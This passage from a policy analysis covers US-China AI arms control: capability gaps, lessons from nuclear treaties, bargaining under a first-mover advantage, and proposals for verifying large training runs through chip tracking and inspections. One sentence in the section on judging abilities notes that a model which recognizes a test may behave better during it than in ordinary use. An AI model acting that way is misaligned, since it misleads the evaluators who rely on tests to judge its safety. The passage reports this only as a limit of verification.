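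The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at only about 3%. A small percentage gap can still be a meaningful lead, since 8 points is less than 5% of Epoch's record score but amounts to months of work at the frontier.

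Suppose that the three leading companies stopped at today's level and everyone else carried on. If past gaps are a guide, the count would grow roughly like this:

| Time after the leaders stop | Who could match today's best models | Governments that could break a limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Three American companies | United States |
| 4 to 14 months | The best Chinese companies | United States and China |
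| Soon afterward, if a Chinese company publishes its weights | Anyone with the hardware to run them | Still mainly the United States and China |
| Up to 4 years | Russia, by Mahmood's estimate of its lag | At least three |

The number of countries that must agree depends on what the agreement is for. An agreement to stop anyone from going beyond today's models needs China from the start, and might need Russia to last. An agreement to keep today's abilities from spreading would need almost every country within about a year, and probably could not work. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the first country to get nuclear weapons upset the balance of power much more than a tenth would. Late arrivals therefore matter less to the military balance, but every additional user of a dangerous model is a new threat to banks and hospitals defending themselves from criminals.

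### Why nuclear weapons persist and chemical weapons mostly do not

Armies could use shells and machine guns instead of gas, and masks protected soldiers from much of its effect. A government that fears invasion has no such replacement for nuclear weapons. Nobody has a reliable defense against a large missile attack either, though the United States is trying to build one called Golden Dome.

Nuclear weapons also made it easier to give up other weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote British analysts who thought biological weapons would add a "negligible" deterrent effect next to a megaton bomb. The great powers could sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, because cheating by others would not endanger them much. Smaller countries that renounced nuclear weapons were often protected by a nuclear-armed ally instead, and such arrangements continue. In March 2026 Emmanuel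 Macron announced plans to enlarge the French arsenal to strengthen the security of other European states, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

The superpowers did agree to limit their surplus warheads, bargaining over the last few thousand while keeping the first few hundred. Once each could retaliate after any attack, one more warhead added little military value, and Emery-Xu and colleagues credit these diminishing returns for the START treaties. The military value of having a technology at all can therefore differ from the value of having more of it. Both were low for gas. For nuclear weapons, the first is very high, but the second is low beyond a certain number.

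### Where frontier AI falls on that scale

Having military AI at all is already very valuable. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, autonomous maneuver and ordinary office work among the military uses of AI. Giving up AI would make an army worse at nearly everything it does, which was never true of giving up poison gas.

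The value of a slightly better model is harder to measure, but cybersecurity tests give some idea of how fast models are improving. Mantell and Stewart report scores on a version of Epoch's index that covers only these tests. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March 2026, and in April GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 165. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171, while the best open-weight model was at 160.

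Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, and they don't measure military advantage. But within a few months, models can go from mostly failing a task to nearly always completing it. In SpireClimb, Epoch's test of long, complex tasks, models play a strategy video game. At first even the best models had trouble winning a single run, but six months later the leaders won more than nine in ten at the basic difficulty. If models improve as quickly at attacking computer networks, a six-month lead could matter a great deal.

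Models from countries behind the leader are also dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A country a few months behind can therefore do a lot of damage to anyone slow to update. The leader still has a better chance against a careful opponent, and it can use its models to find and repair its own weaknesses first.

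AI would move further up the scale if it threatened nuclear deterrence. If one side could use AI to find and destroy the other's missiles before launch, AI would be more valuable militarily than nuclear weapons, though nobody has shown that it can do this. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether AI with general human-level abilities would alter the nuclear balance or would mainly give more actors destructive power.

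On present evidence, frontier AI sits near the nuclear end of the scale, and in one respect beyond it, because there is no known level at which more AI capability would stop being useful. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the American defense think tank NIPP (2026), call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap. They see the rivalry as a contest over industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. The think tank CNAS (2026) nevertheless calls military AI the most tractable subject for American and Chinese negotiators, since both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. The argument holds for preventing accidents, but it does not show that either government would give up a military advantage.

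### The claim that rivals sign only as equals

According to Chris McGuire, every strategic arms agreement between two countries came either at overall strategic parity, meaning rough equality in the capability to be limited, or after one side had decided that it could not win and had better lock in its disadvantage. McGuire, a former American official who worked on arms control with Russia and later led AI policy toward China, made this claim in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published on September 24, 2026. The claim in its present form appears to originate with him, and Mahmood's November column repeats it in nearly the same words.

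His own examples make up most of this table. The entries on the balance in 1963 and on the Non-Proliferation Treaty are additions.

| Agreement | Terms | Balance at the time | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Same ban on all but underground tests | United States far ahead in warheads | Poorly |
| SALT I (1972) | Froze missile numbers, with more on the Soviet side | United States ahead in warheads per missile | Yes, if the two leads canceled out |
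| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Same caps on missile defenses | United States ahead in technology, Soviet Union in deployment | Partly |
| SALT II (1979), START (1991), New START (2010) | Same caps on missiles and bombers | Rough nuclear parity | Yes |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, United States 846 | Gorbachev thought he could not afford the race | Yes, as an accepted loss |
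| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five states keep nuclear weapons, the rest renounce them | Extremely unequal | Not a bilateral treaty |

The 1963 test ban treaty is the clearest problem for the parity explanation. McGuire argues that both sides had already run large numbers of tests, but this gave them parity only in test data. The United States still had several times as many warheads. His earlier article, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, offers another explanation. Nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the two countries signed the test ban and a hotline agreement within nine months of it. Shared fear after the crisis, rather than parity, seems to have led them to agree. However, the treaty restricted them less than it might have, because both could keep developing weapons through underground tests.

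"Overall parity" is also vague enough that it can be interpreted to fit the case. In 1972 each side led in something, and McGuire judges that the leads balanced. Without separate evidence of what the losing leader believed, the clause about accepting defeat can be used to explain most of the remaining unequal treaties. There is some such evidence for 1987, since Gorbachev had made his position plain to Reagan at Reykjavik the year before. But the whole record is a handful of agreements between the same two countries, so it would be rash to treat the pattern as a law.

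The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that very unequal states can make a lasting bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and got help with civilian nuclear power. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the great powers protected states that complied and threatened those that did not. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the council, suggests that the treaty might one day be a model for AI safety. It could be a model for what the United States and China ask of everyone else, but it offers little evidence of what they would accept from each other, because the treaty let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons, and China would not rely on American protection in place of its own AI.

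A narrower version of McGuire's claim still holds. None of these treaties made a country give up a lead it believed it could use. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came closest to doing so, since the Americans had the better technology, but they expected cheap Soviet missiles to overwhelm any defense they built. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the United States withdrew once missile defense began to look workable.

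One way around inequality is to set the limit high enough that nobody has to cut. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, a number all three are already below. He concedes that the pledge would not stop China from moving toward parity in warheads, and hopes only to buy time for talks. A ceiling on AI somewhat above today's best model would also require no cuts when it was signed. But the leader would reach the ceiling first and its rival would then catch up, so the leader would lose a usable lead, which no government in the table agreed to do.

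### Whether Washington should first extend its lead

McGuire concludes that the United States should widen its AI lead over China before it negotiates. Writing before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he weighed letting China catch up and hoping it behaved well, waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, and applying "maximum pressure" by tightening export controls on chips. He thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China would then have reason to want even modest limits on American models, and would expect those models to detect any cheating. In September, when he put the lead at six months to a year, he still considered an agreement extremely unlikely for now, because China believed it could overtake the United States.

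Some of his evidence supports him. At the only official AI dialogue under Joe Biden, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. But he also reports that leading Chinese military strategists think Soviet concessions in arms control hastened the Soviet Union's decline. People who believe that are unlikely to want to copy Gorbachev's position in 1987, and a wider gap might make them less willing to sign an agreement. China Books Review's *Before parity* describes another possible response, in which Beijing would build good-enough AI into its hardware and try to stop the United States from turning better models into practical advantages.

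Others would negotiate sooner. The Wire China reports Mallaby's view that the chip controls have failed and that the two countries should seek a safety agreement, as the superpowers did on nuclear weapons. Beall (2026), the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, agrees with McGuire that Washington has leverage over the inputs China needs. But Beall wanted Trump to use it at once for a narrow framework on AI weapons and runaway systems, with unlimited competition on everything else. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, favors keeping the lead while talking with China. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes the most modest proposal, an exchange of technical practices without a negotiated deal.

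This dispute arises partly because people are discussing different kinds of agreement. An exchange of safety practices doesn't change either side's strength, so it requires neither parity nor a large lead. Lonergan says the same of the incident channel and dialogue that the two governments set up in 2026, which she classes as confidence-building. McGuire's argument applies to limits on development, where it has some force, but it has a drawback he says little about. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's view that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. A longer lead would let these companies be more cautious, but only if they were willing to give some of it up, and each month they gave up would reduce the leverage over Beijing.

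### How a lasting advantage would change the bargain

A first-mover advantage is what a country gains by reaching some level of AI before its rival. If the advantage is permanent and the leader is confident of getting there first, joining an agreement would mean trading the dominance it expects for a share of the advantage. A simple model shows when it makes sense for the leader to refuse.

Suppose the winner of a race gets *V* and the loser gets nothing. An agreement is worth *S* in total, and its terms decide how the two sides divide it. Let *a* be the leader's estimate of its own chance of winning, and *b* the follower's estimate of its own chance. Each side signs only if its share is at least as large as what it expects from racing, which is *aV* for the leader and *bV* for the follower. Some division satisfies both if

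$$S \ge (a+b)V$$

The numbers below are invented, with *S* = 12.

| Beliefs | *a* | *b* | *V* | Expected from racing (leader, follower) | Equal terms, 6 each | Any terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race is even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5, 5 | Both sign | Possible |
| Both expect the leader to win | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 8, 2 | Leader refuses | Possible, such as 9 and 3 |
| Each is optimistic | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 8, 5 | Leader refuses | Impossible |
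| The leader will probably win, and for good | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 16, 4 | Leader refuses | Impossible |
| As above, but with an even chance that the advantage fades to nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 on average | 8, 2 | Leader refuses | Possible |

In the fourth row, victory lasts, so it is worth more to the leader than everything the agreement offers, and no concession from the follower is enough. In the last row, the leader is just as likely to win but doubts that the victory will last, which makes a deal possible again. An even chance that the race would ruin both countries also makes a deal possible. Doubt about who will win, by contrast, brings the two sides close enough for equal terms.

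This may explain McGuire's pattern better than parity does. Equal caps are easy to write down and suit rivals who think they have similar chances. Unequal rivals need unequal terms, as in 1987, or a separate benefit, such as access to the leader's models. McGuire's strategy would help if it lowered Beijing's hopes, moving the two countries from the third row to the second. If it also persuaded Washington that victory was near and permanent, it would move them to the fourth row.

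Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same argument without the arithmetic. A state that does not know whether it will win or lose a race has reason to limit the race and protect the loser. As it grows more confident of winning, it wants less governance, or prefers rules that keep other countries out.

The two governments' public statements put them closest to the third row. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. It is much less certain that a victory would last. From 2023 to the end of 2025, America's lead over China on Epoch's index never exceeded 14 months. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that leaders could pull away once AI systems produce discoveries that build on one another. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the recent trend, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is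 a single data point. If the next few American models also beat the trend and the Chinese ones fall further behind, Washington will have more reason to expect its advantage to last, and so less reason to bargain.

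## Verifying AI development compared with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Even if the United States and China both preferred limiting AI to racing, neither would keep to a limit for long without knowing whether the other was complying. Published ratings of AI's verifiability range from very poor to good, partly because checking compliance means something different for each technology. An inspector may weigh plutonium, x-ray a truck or take samples at a chemical plant, but verifying a limit on AI would require finding out what a data center's computers did over the past month.

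### What inspectors observe in each field

*Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by Panda and James McKeon, separates two kinds of nuclear verification that AI researchers often treat as one. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors check that a country's civilian nuclear program stays civilian, while arms control inspectors check that a rival keeps to agreed limits on its weapons.

The IAEA tries to detect the loss of enough nuclear material for a bomb, about 8 kilograms in the case of plutonium, while there is still time to act. If the material could go almost directly into a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss within a month. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the agency carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities. It uses cameras and seals to monitor them between visits. The system is weakest at finding undeclared sites.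 Iran, for example, began its secret program in the late 1990s, several years before an opposition group exposed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

Missile inspections were more intrusive. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and watched every truck that left. The Americans were looking for the banned SS-20, which had the same first stage as the SS-25, a missile the treaty allowed. Soviet inspectors did the same job at a plant in Utah. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* uses this case to show how much arms control has relied on physical measurement. The later New START treaty had no resident inspectors at missile factories, and Wasil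 and colleagues suggest that cost and greater trust may explain the change.

Chemical weapons inspectors visit declared plants and watch governments destroy their stockpiles. A member country that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection, which the accused country cannot refuse and which can start within 12 hours of notice. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments have not requested one against violators backed by a great power.

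Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, can only consult one another about suspicions and volunteer information about their own work.

| | What inspectors observe | Who inspects | How intrusively | How a major violation came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that handle them | The IAEA | Visits, cameras and seals at declared sites | An opposition group exposed Iran's program after several years |
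| Nuclear missiles | Missiles, bases and factory gates | The rival country | Inspections at short notice, and for some plants a permanent presence | Russia openly stopped New START inspections in 2022; Washington declared a violation about five months later |
| Chemical weapons | Declared plants, stockpiles and their destruction | An international agency | Routine visits, with a right to challenge inspections | Syria's attacks showed that it had not given up its weapons |
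| Biological weapons | Only what governments volunteer | Nobody | Not at all | A defector revealed the Soviet program after 16 years |
| Frontier AI (proposals) | Chips, data centers and records of computation | Undecided | From satellite images to inspectors inside companies | No case yet; a large training run might take a month |

Routine visits to declared sites did not uncover the violation in any of these four cases. The visits are still useful because they push violators to build a second, secret set of facilities, which is slow and expensive. An AI developer might not need a second set, since the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work on the same day.

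### The Uppsala studies of past inspections

At a two-day event held by the Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined who did the inspecting under 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. An international institution supplied the inspectors 4.9% of the time in those treaties and 47.4% of the time in treaties with more members. With many members, mutual inspection becomes hard to organize, and a neutral agency's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

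The study also found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of countries inspecting each other. Examples are the IAEA's cameras and the 337 facilities around the world that monitor for nuclear tests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of compute, with site visits to follow up on anything unusual.

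This is a sensible design, but the finding gives it only modest support. The finding is based on what negotiators wrote into treaties, not on how often each method detected violations. An agency with a small staff and a thousand sites would favor cameras whether or not they worked better than people. Remote monitoring also suits nuclear tests unusually well, because the ground shaking from an explosion can be detected thousands of miles away. Forbidden and permitted training runs both use electricity and produce heat, so detecting either would not show that a run was forbidden.

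Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify three limits to their comparison. First, civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to judge whether an ability is dangerous. Second, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Third, AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work.

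Governments could solve the pay problem by paying inspectors more. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend on chips. The dual-use problem is much harder, and governments could not solve it by spending more.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same event, tried to measure how strong each treaty's inspections are. It scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and how much inspectors could see. START I scored 58.69 and the INF Treaty 53.74, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged only about 14 points more than the others. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the scores better than danger does. In their view, Washington and Moscow could each demand strict inspections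 because they had equally much to lose.

That is encouraging for a deal between the United States and China, which are closer to equal than most treaty partners. But the 2015 Iran deal, which scored 48.82, doesn't fit this explanation well, since inspectors examined only Iran's program. Iran accepted the inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions, so a strong incentive may substitute for symmetry. Independent verification has also been in decline for thirty years, after expanding from the 1970s to the 1990s, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre.

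### Why inspections can help an enemy

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is so rare because of the transparency trade-off, in which inspectors who see enough to judge compliance may also see weaknesses to exploit in a later war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would satisfy the inspecting country without exposing the inspected country to too much risk.

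Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors' access is scored from 0 to 10. The inspecting country needs at least 6 to feel safe, but the inspected country will tolerate at most 5, so they cannot agree on a level of access. If a new instrument gives the same assurance with access of only 4, agreement becomes possible.

In *Proving the Negative*, the computer scientist Mark Daley (2026) applies the theory to AI by contrasting missile silos with fermenters. Satellites can count silos, which stay in one place and have little other use. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets. Daley places large data centers between the two. They are big, give off a lot of heat and use a lot of power, but a single one may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at once. An inspector who checked the size of a training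 run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading company organizes its research.

Cryptography might ease the problem. An article in Lawfare describes methods by which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to another that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. A company could use these methods to show that a training run had stayed below a limit. But the proof would cover only the data that went into the program, so it could not show that the company had no other chips running elsewhere.

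### Verifying that companies declare large training runs

Daley considers a deliberately demanding rule. The United States and China would each have to announce in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and anyone carrying out such a run would have to declare it and accept monitoring. The rule would give each government warning of what the other is building, without capping training runs. He thinks both might want that warning if neither could count on a small lead becoming permanent.

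The size of the threshold decides what inspectors have to look for. Take a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip manages in practice. The time that *N* chips need to reach the threshold is

$$t = \frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times N} \text{ seconds}$$

| Chips | Time to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
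| 1,000 | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | About 10 months |
| 100,000 | About 1 month |

Inspectors could therefore ignore a university with a thousand chips. But they would have only a month to catch a violator with 100,000, and less time if the chips were newer.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that each declared run happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centers did nothing else of comparable size, and that there are no large hidden data centers. A sensible cheat would target the weakest check, so if three checks would each catch a violation 90% of the time and the fourth only 30% of the time, the whole system would catch that cheat about 30% of the time.

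**Finding data centers** is the easiest part to begin now. Satellites can photograph large sites and measure their heat, and investigators can study electricity use and the records of companies that sell cooling equipment. The task has become easier in one respect, because the computing resources needed for frontier training have roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A government could still put a data center underground, underwater or inside an ordinary factory. It could also spread one training run across many small sites, and techniques for doing so are improving. But hiding a site takes more contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

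**Counting chips.** Inspectors would compare the makers' production and sales records with the chips that each country declares, and visit random samples to confirm where they are. This is easier because few companies make the chips, and Scher and colleagues base their proposed halt on this kind of tracking. Chips that companies sold before anyone kept a register would be harder to trace. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center chips in 2023. If inspectors lost track of 1% of them, the roughly 40,000 missing chips could reach the threshold in about ten weeks, assuming they were as fast as those in the example.

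**Checking workload records.** Inspectors next need to know what the declared chips were used for. Companies already keep detailed logs, but a government could falsify them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three technical ways to check the logs.

- The chips themselves could produce signed records of each computation. This would show the most, but their security has a poor history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
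- Separate devices could copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors could compare it with what the company declared. Engineers can add some versions to existing machines. The strongest versions would require them to redesign the equipment that links the chips.
- Power meters could estimate how much work the chips did, while inspectors reran random pieces of the declared training to see whether they got the same results. The meters are imprecise, and a clever cheat might fake the pieces.

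Researchers would have to solve hard problems in all three before a government could rely on them against a capable rival. But Amodo, the engineering firm behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is already testing network devices on a rack of Nvidia chips.

One draft scheme by the researcher Naci Cankaya avoids having to trust the other side's electronics. *If you can't trust, then verify* explains that a piece of glass would split the light in the fiber-optic cable leaving a data center, giving both sides identical copies of the traffic. The inspectors' computer would record only a short fingerprint of each file. Later, the inspectors would choose files at random, and a sealed computer inside the building would repeat the calculation and report only whether the result matched and the calculation was allowed.

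If a share *p* of the traffic breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. After 300 clean checks, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the traffic breaks the rules, and after 10,000 clean checks, that less than 0.03% does.

The number of checks needed to limit cheating to a given share of the computing does not depend on the size of the data center. A compute threshold, however, depends on the amount of computing, so inspectors of a larger fleet would need proportionally more checks to enforce it. On a fleet of a million chips, 1% is 10,000 chips, enough to reach the threshold in the example within a year. Cankaya also designed the scheme mainly for models that answer users' questions, where each answer is a separate file. In a training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly,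 and repeating part of the run could tie up the whole data center.

**Inspecting on challenge.** The last step requires a legal right more than new technology. Inspectors can already count chips and question staff at a suspicious site if the government lets them in. The 12 hours' notice in the chemical convention would be too short to remove 100,000 chips but long enough to erase many records, so an AI treaty would have to require companies to store copies elsewhere. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to accuse a powerful rival.

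People may be the most useful source of information at this stage. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. An agreement could give such employees regular private meetings with inspectors and rewards for reporting violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers these methods the most ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team under surveillance. They will also become less effective as AI systems do more of the research.

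| Step | What works now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data centers | Satellite images, electricity data and suppliers' records | A reliable way to find disguised sites or runs spread over many small ones |
| Counting chips | Makers' records and visits to samples | Records of older chips and serial numbers that are hard to fake |
| Checking workload records | Company logs, interviews and whistleblowers | Devices and tests that a hostile government cannot fool |
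| Inspecting on challenge | Counting chips and questioning staff | A right of entry and a safe way to examine models and code |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on data centers within a few years, but that AI in weapons and mobile devices would be much harder to verify. That seems right for a rule like Daley's, which concerns industrial sites. Because developing this verification could take a few years, an agreement signed tomorrow would at first depend on people and paperwork.

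### Putting inspectors inside AI companies

Some advocates think that human inspectors and company records are enough to verify AI development. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of experiments, but not change anything. Much of the monitoring system already exists, because many companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could check compliance with quite detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI systems may do research without supervision.

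The obvious drawback of inspections is that they would expose secrets. A leading company that showed its code and research plans to a rival's inspectors would give up much of its lead. The essay replies that spies and departing employees already leak so much that inspections would change little, but this understates the difference between stealing some secrets and receiving all of them. If leaks were that bad, Washington would have less reason to guard the lead so carefully.

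Still, the proposal usefully narrows the case against verification. Nobody can yet verify an AI agreement without exposing secrets, which is a more accurate claim than the one pessimists often make, that nobody can verify one at all. A government frightened enough of an uncontrolled AI might accept the exposure.

### How solving one problem can worsen another

Daley mainly argues that better technology may not make this choice easier. Inspectors can also use software that detects forbidden training runs to draw conclusions from innocent records. They might learn how often a company starts new experiments from a series of compliance reports, or how reliable a country's computing base is from records of broken chips. They could also keep the records and analyze them again years later with stronger AI.

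He describes the result as a loop. A government that fears espionage hands over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter inspections, which make the fear of espionage worse. In the invented example above, the new instrument lowered the access that inspectors needed from 6 to 4. But if it also let them learn more from everything they saw, the inspected country might lower the maximum access it would allow from 5 to 3, and the two would again be unable to agree.

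This is a good reason to distrust any promise that engineers will remove the trade-off, but Daley does not show that the loop usually prevents them from doing so. The outcome depends on which of the two quantities changes more, and nobody has measured either. Cryptographic methods aim to limit what inspectors can infer, and he mentions early work that reduced leaks in six narrow tasks. American and Soviet inspectors also spent years at each other's missile plants without leading the two countries to make ever stricter demands.

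Daley proposes what he calls filterability: the inspected country should be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, so that it doesn't have to trust their promise to ignore everything else. He also wants both countries to test monitoring tools together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, though it took two decades. Daley hopes these measures would slow the loop but doubts they could break it.

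### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side needed a right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

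Daley points out that neither number came from seismologists. As an invented example, if a country had 100 suspicious tremors a year and five were secret tests, three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits would have a 31% chance. Seven visits are clearly better, but whether either chance is adequate depends on how much damage a few secret tests could do and how badly a cheating country would suffer if caught.

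With the payoffs in the earlier example of repeated cooperation, a one-in-nine chance of discovery each year was enough to make cheating unprofitable, so even three inspections would have been sufficient. If cheating had offered a larger gain or carried a weaker punishment, seven inspections might not have been enough.

Opponents of the test ban had real technical arguments. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, and nobody knew exactly how well this would work. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, says opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity unnoticed. He expects the same dispute over AI, where someone will always be able to imagine a training run that inspectors would miss and will therefore call the whole agreement unverifiable.

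Panda and McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. They accept that governments can never quite dismiss the worst case when a technology has large consequences. Fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, shaped American planning throughout the Cold War. But they think politics has blocked nuclear verification more often than technology has. On this view, a verification system can miss small violations and still be worth having, as long as it catches significant cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Daley reaches much the same standard.

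The standard is harder to meet for AI than for nuclear testing. A few secret nuclear tests in 1963 would not have changed the balance of power before other countries could react, but missing a single AI training run could be disastrous if pessimists are right that a lead in AI can become permanent. If leads keep fading as quickly as they have so far, even an imperfect verification system would do a lot of good. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends starting with an incomplete system, designed so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they want to.

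### Counting computation and judging ability

Every step in Daley's rule measures how much computation a developer used, but governments fear what the resulting model can do, and computation is only a rough guide to that. As training methods improve, a run below the threshold next year may produce a model that would need a declared run today. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Daley defends the threshold as a warning sign that is practical to monitor for now, and expects the parties to keep changing what they monitor.

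Inspectors could measure a model's abilities more directly by running it on a secure computer, giving it tasks related to cyberattacks or biological weapons, and leaving with only a pass or fail result. They would first have to confirm that it was the same model the company was using, so this check depends on the others. They would also need tests that reliably reveal danger, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats writing such tests as a separate, unsolved problem. A pass is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

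In the SS-20 case, inspectors could use an x-ray or a tape measure to determine what was inside a missile canister, and the missile would still be the same the next day. No measurement of an AI model's file shows what the model will do, and its owner can retrain it overnight. The problem is worst for military systems. Lin (2025) argues that limits on AI in nuclear command would be extremely hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections.

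Counting computation is therefore the more practical basis for a first agreement, although it doesn't measure safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that no fixed limit could hold indefinitely, because chips keep getting faster and more numerous while training methods improve. It proposes using verification to monitor the newest models, so that other countries have time to prepare defenses before the same abilities become cheap to develop.

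## Whether control of AI chips can make up for unfavorable conditions

Inspectors can count computation only if they know where the chips are. Advanced AI chips are easier to locate because their supply chain has several chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that a government can control access. Much of the optimists' case depends on these chokepoints. But good control of chips would also have to offset the conditions on which AI rates badly, above all its military value.

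### Five stages with few suppliers

Production begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses these machines to fabricate nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor that supply it with data. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes HBM as perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. TSMC joins the memory to the processor, and cloud companies and AI developers install the finished chips in data centers.

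The table combines figures from that overview with Epoch AI's study of the Chinese chip designer Huawei and its data on AI chips.

| Stage | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML makes all EUV machines | Its own EUV machines are unlikely before 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips | The best process at SMIC, its leading manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
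| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it | Two domestic makers are starting to expand production |
| Chip design | Nvidia: about half of AI chips sold by late 2025, and over 66% of computing capacity | Huawei: about 6% of chips in 2025 |
| Data centers | The United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 | About 10%, including chips made in China |

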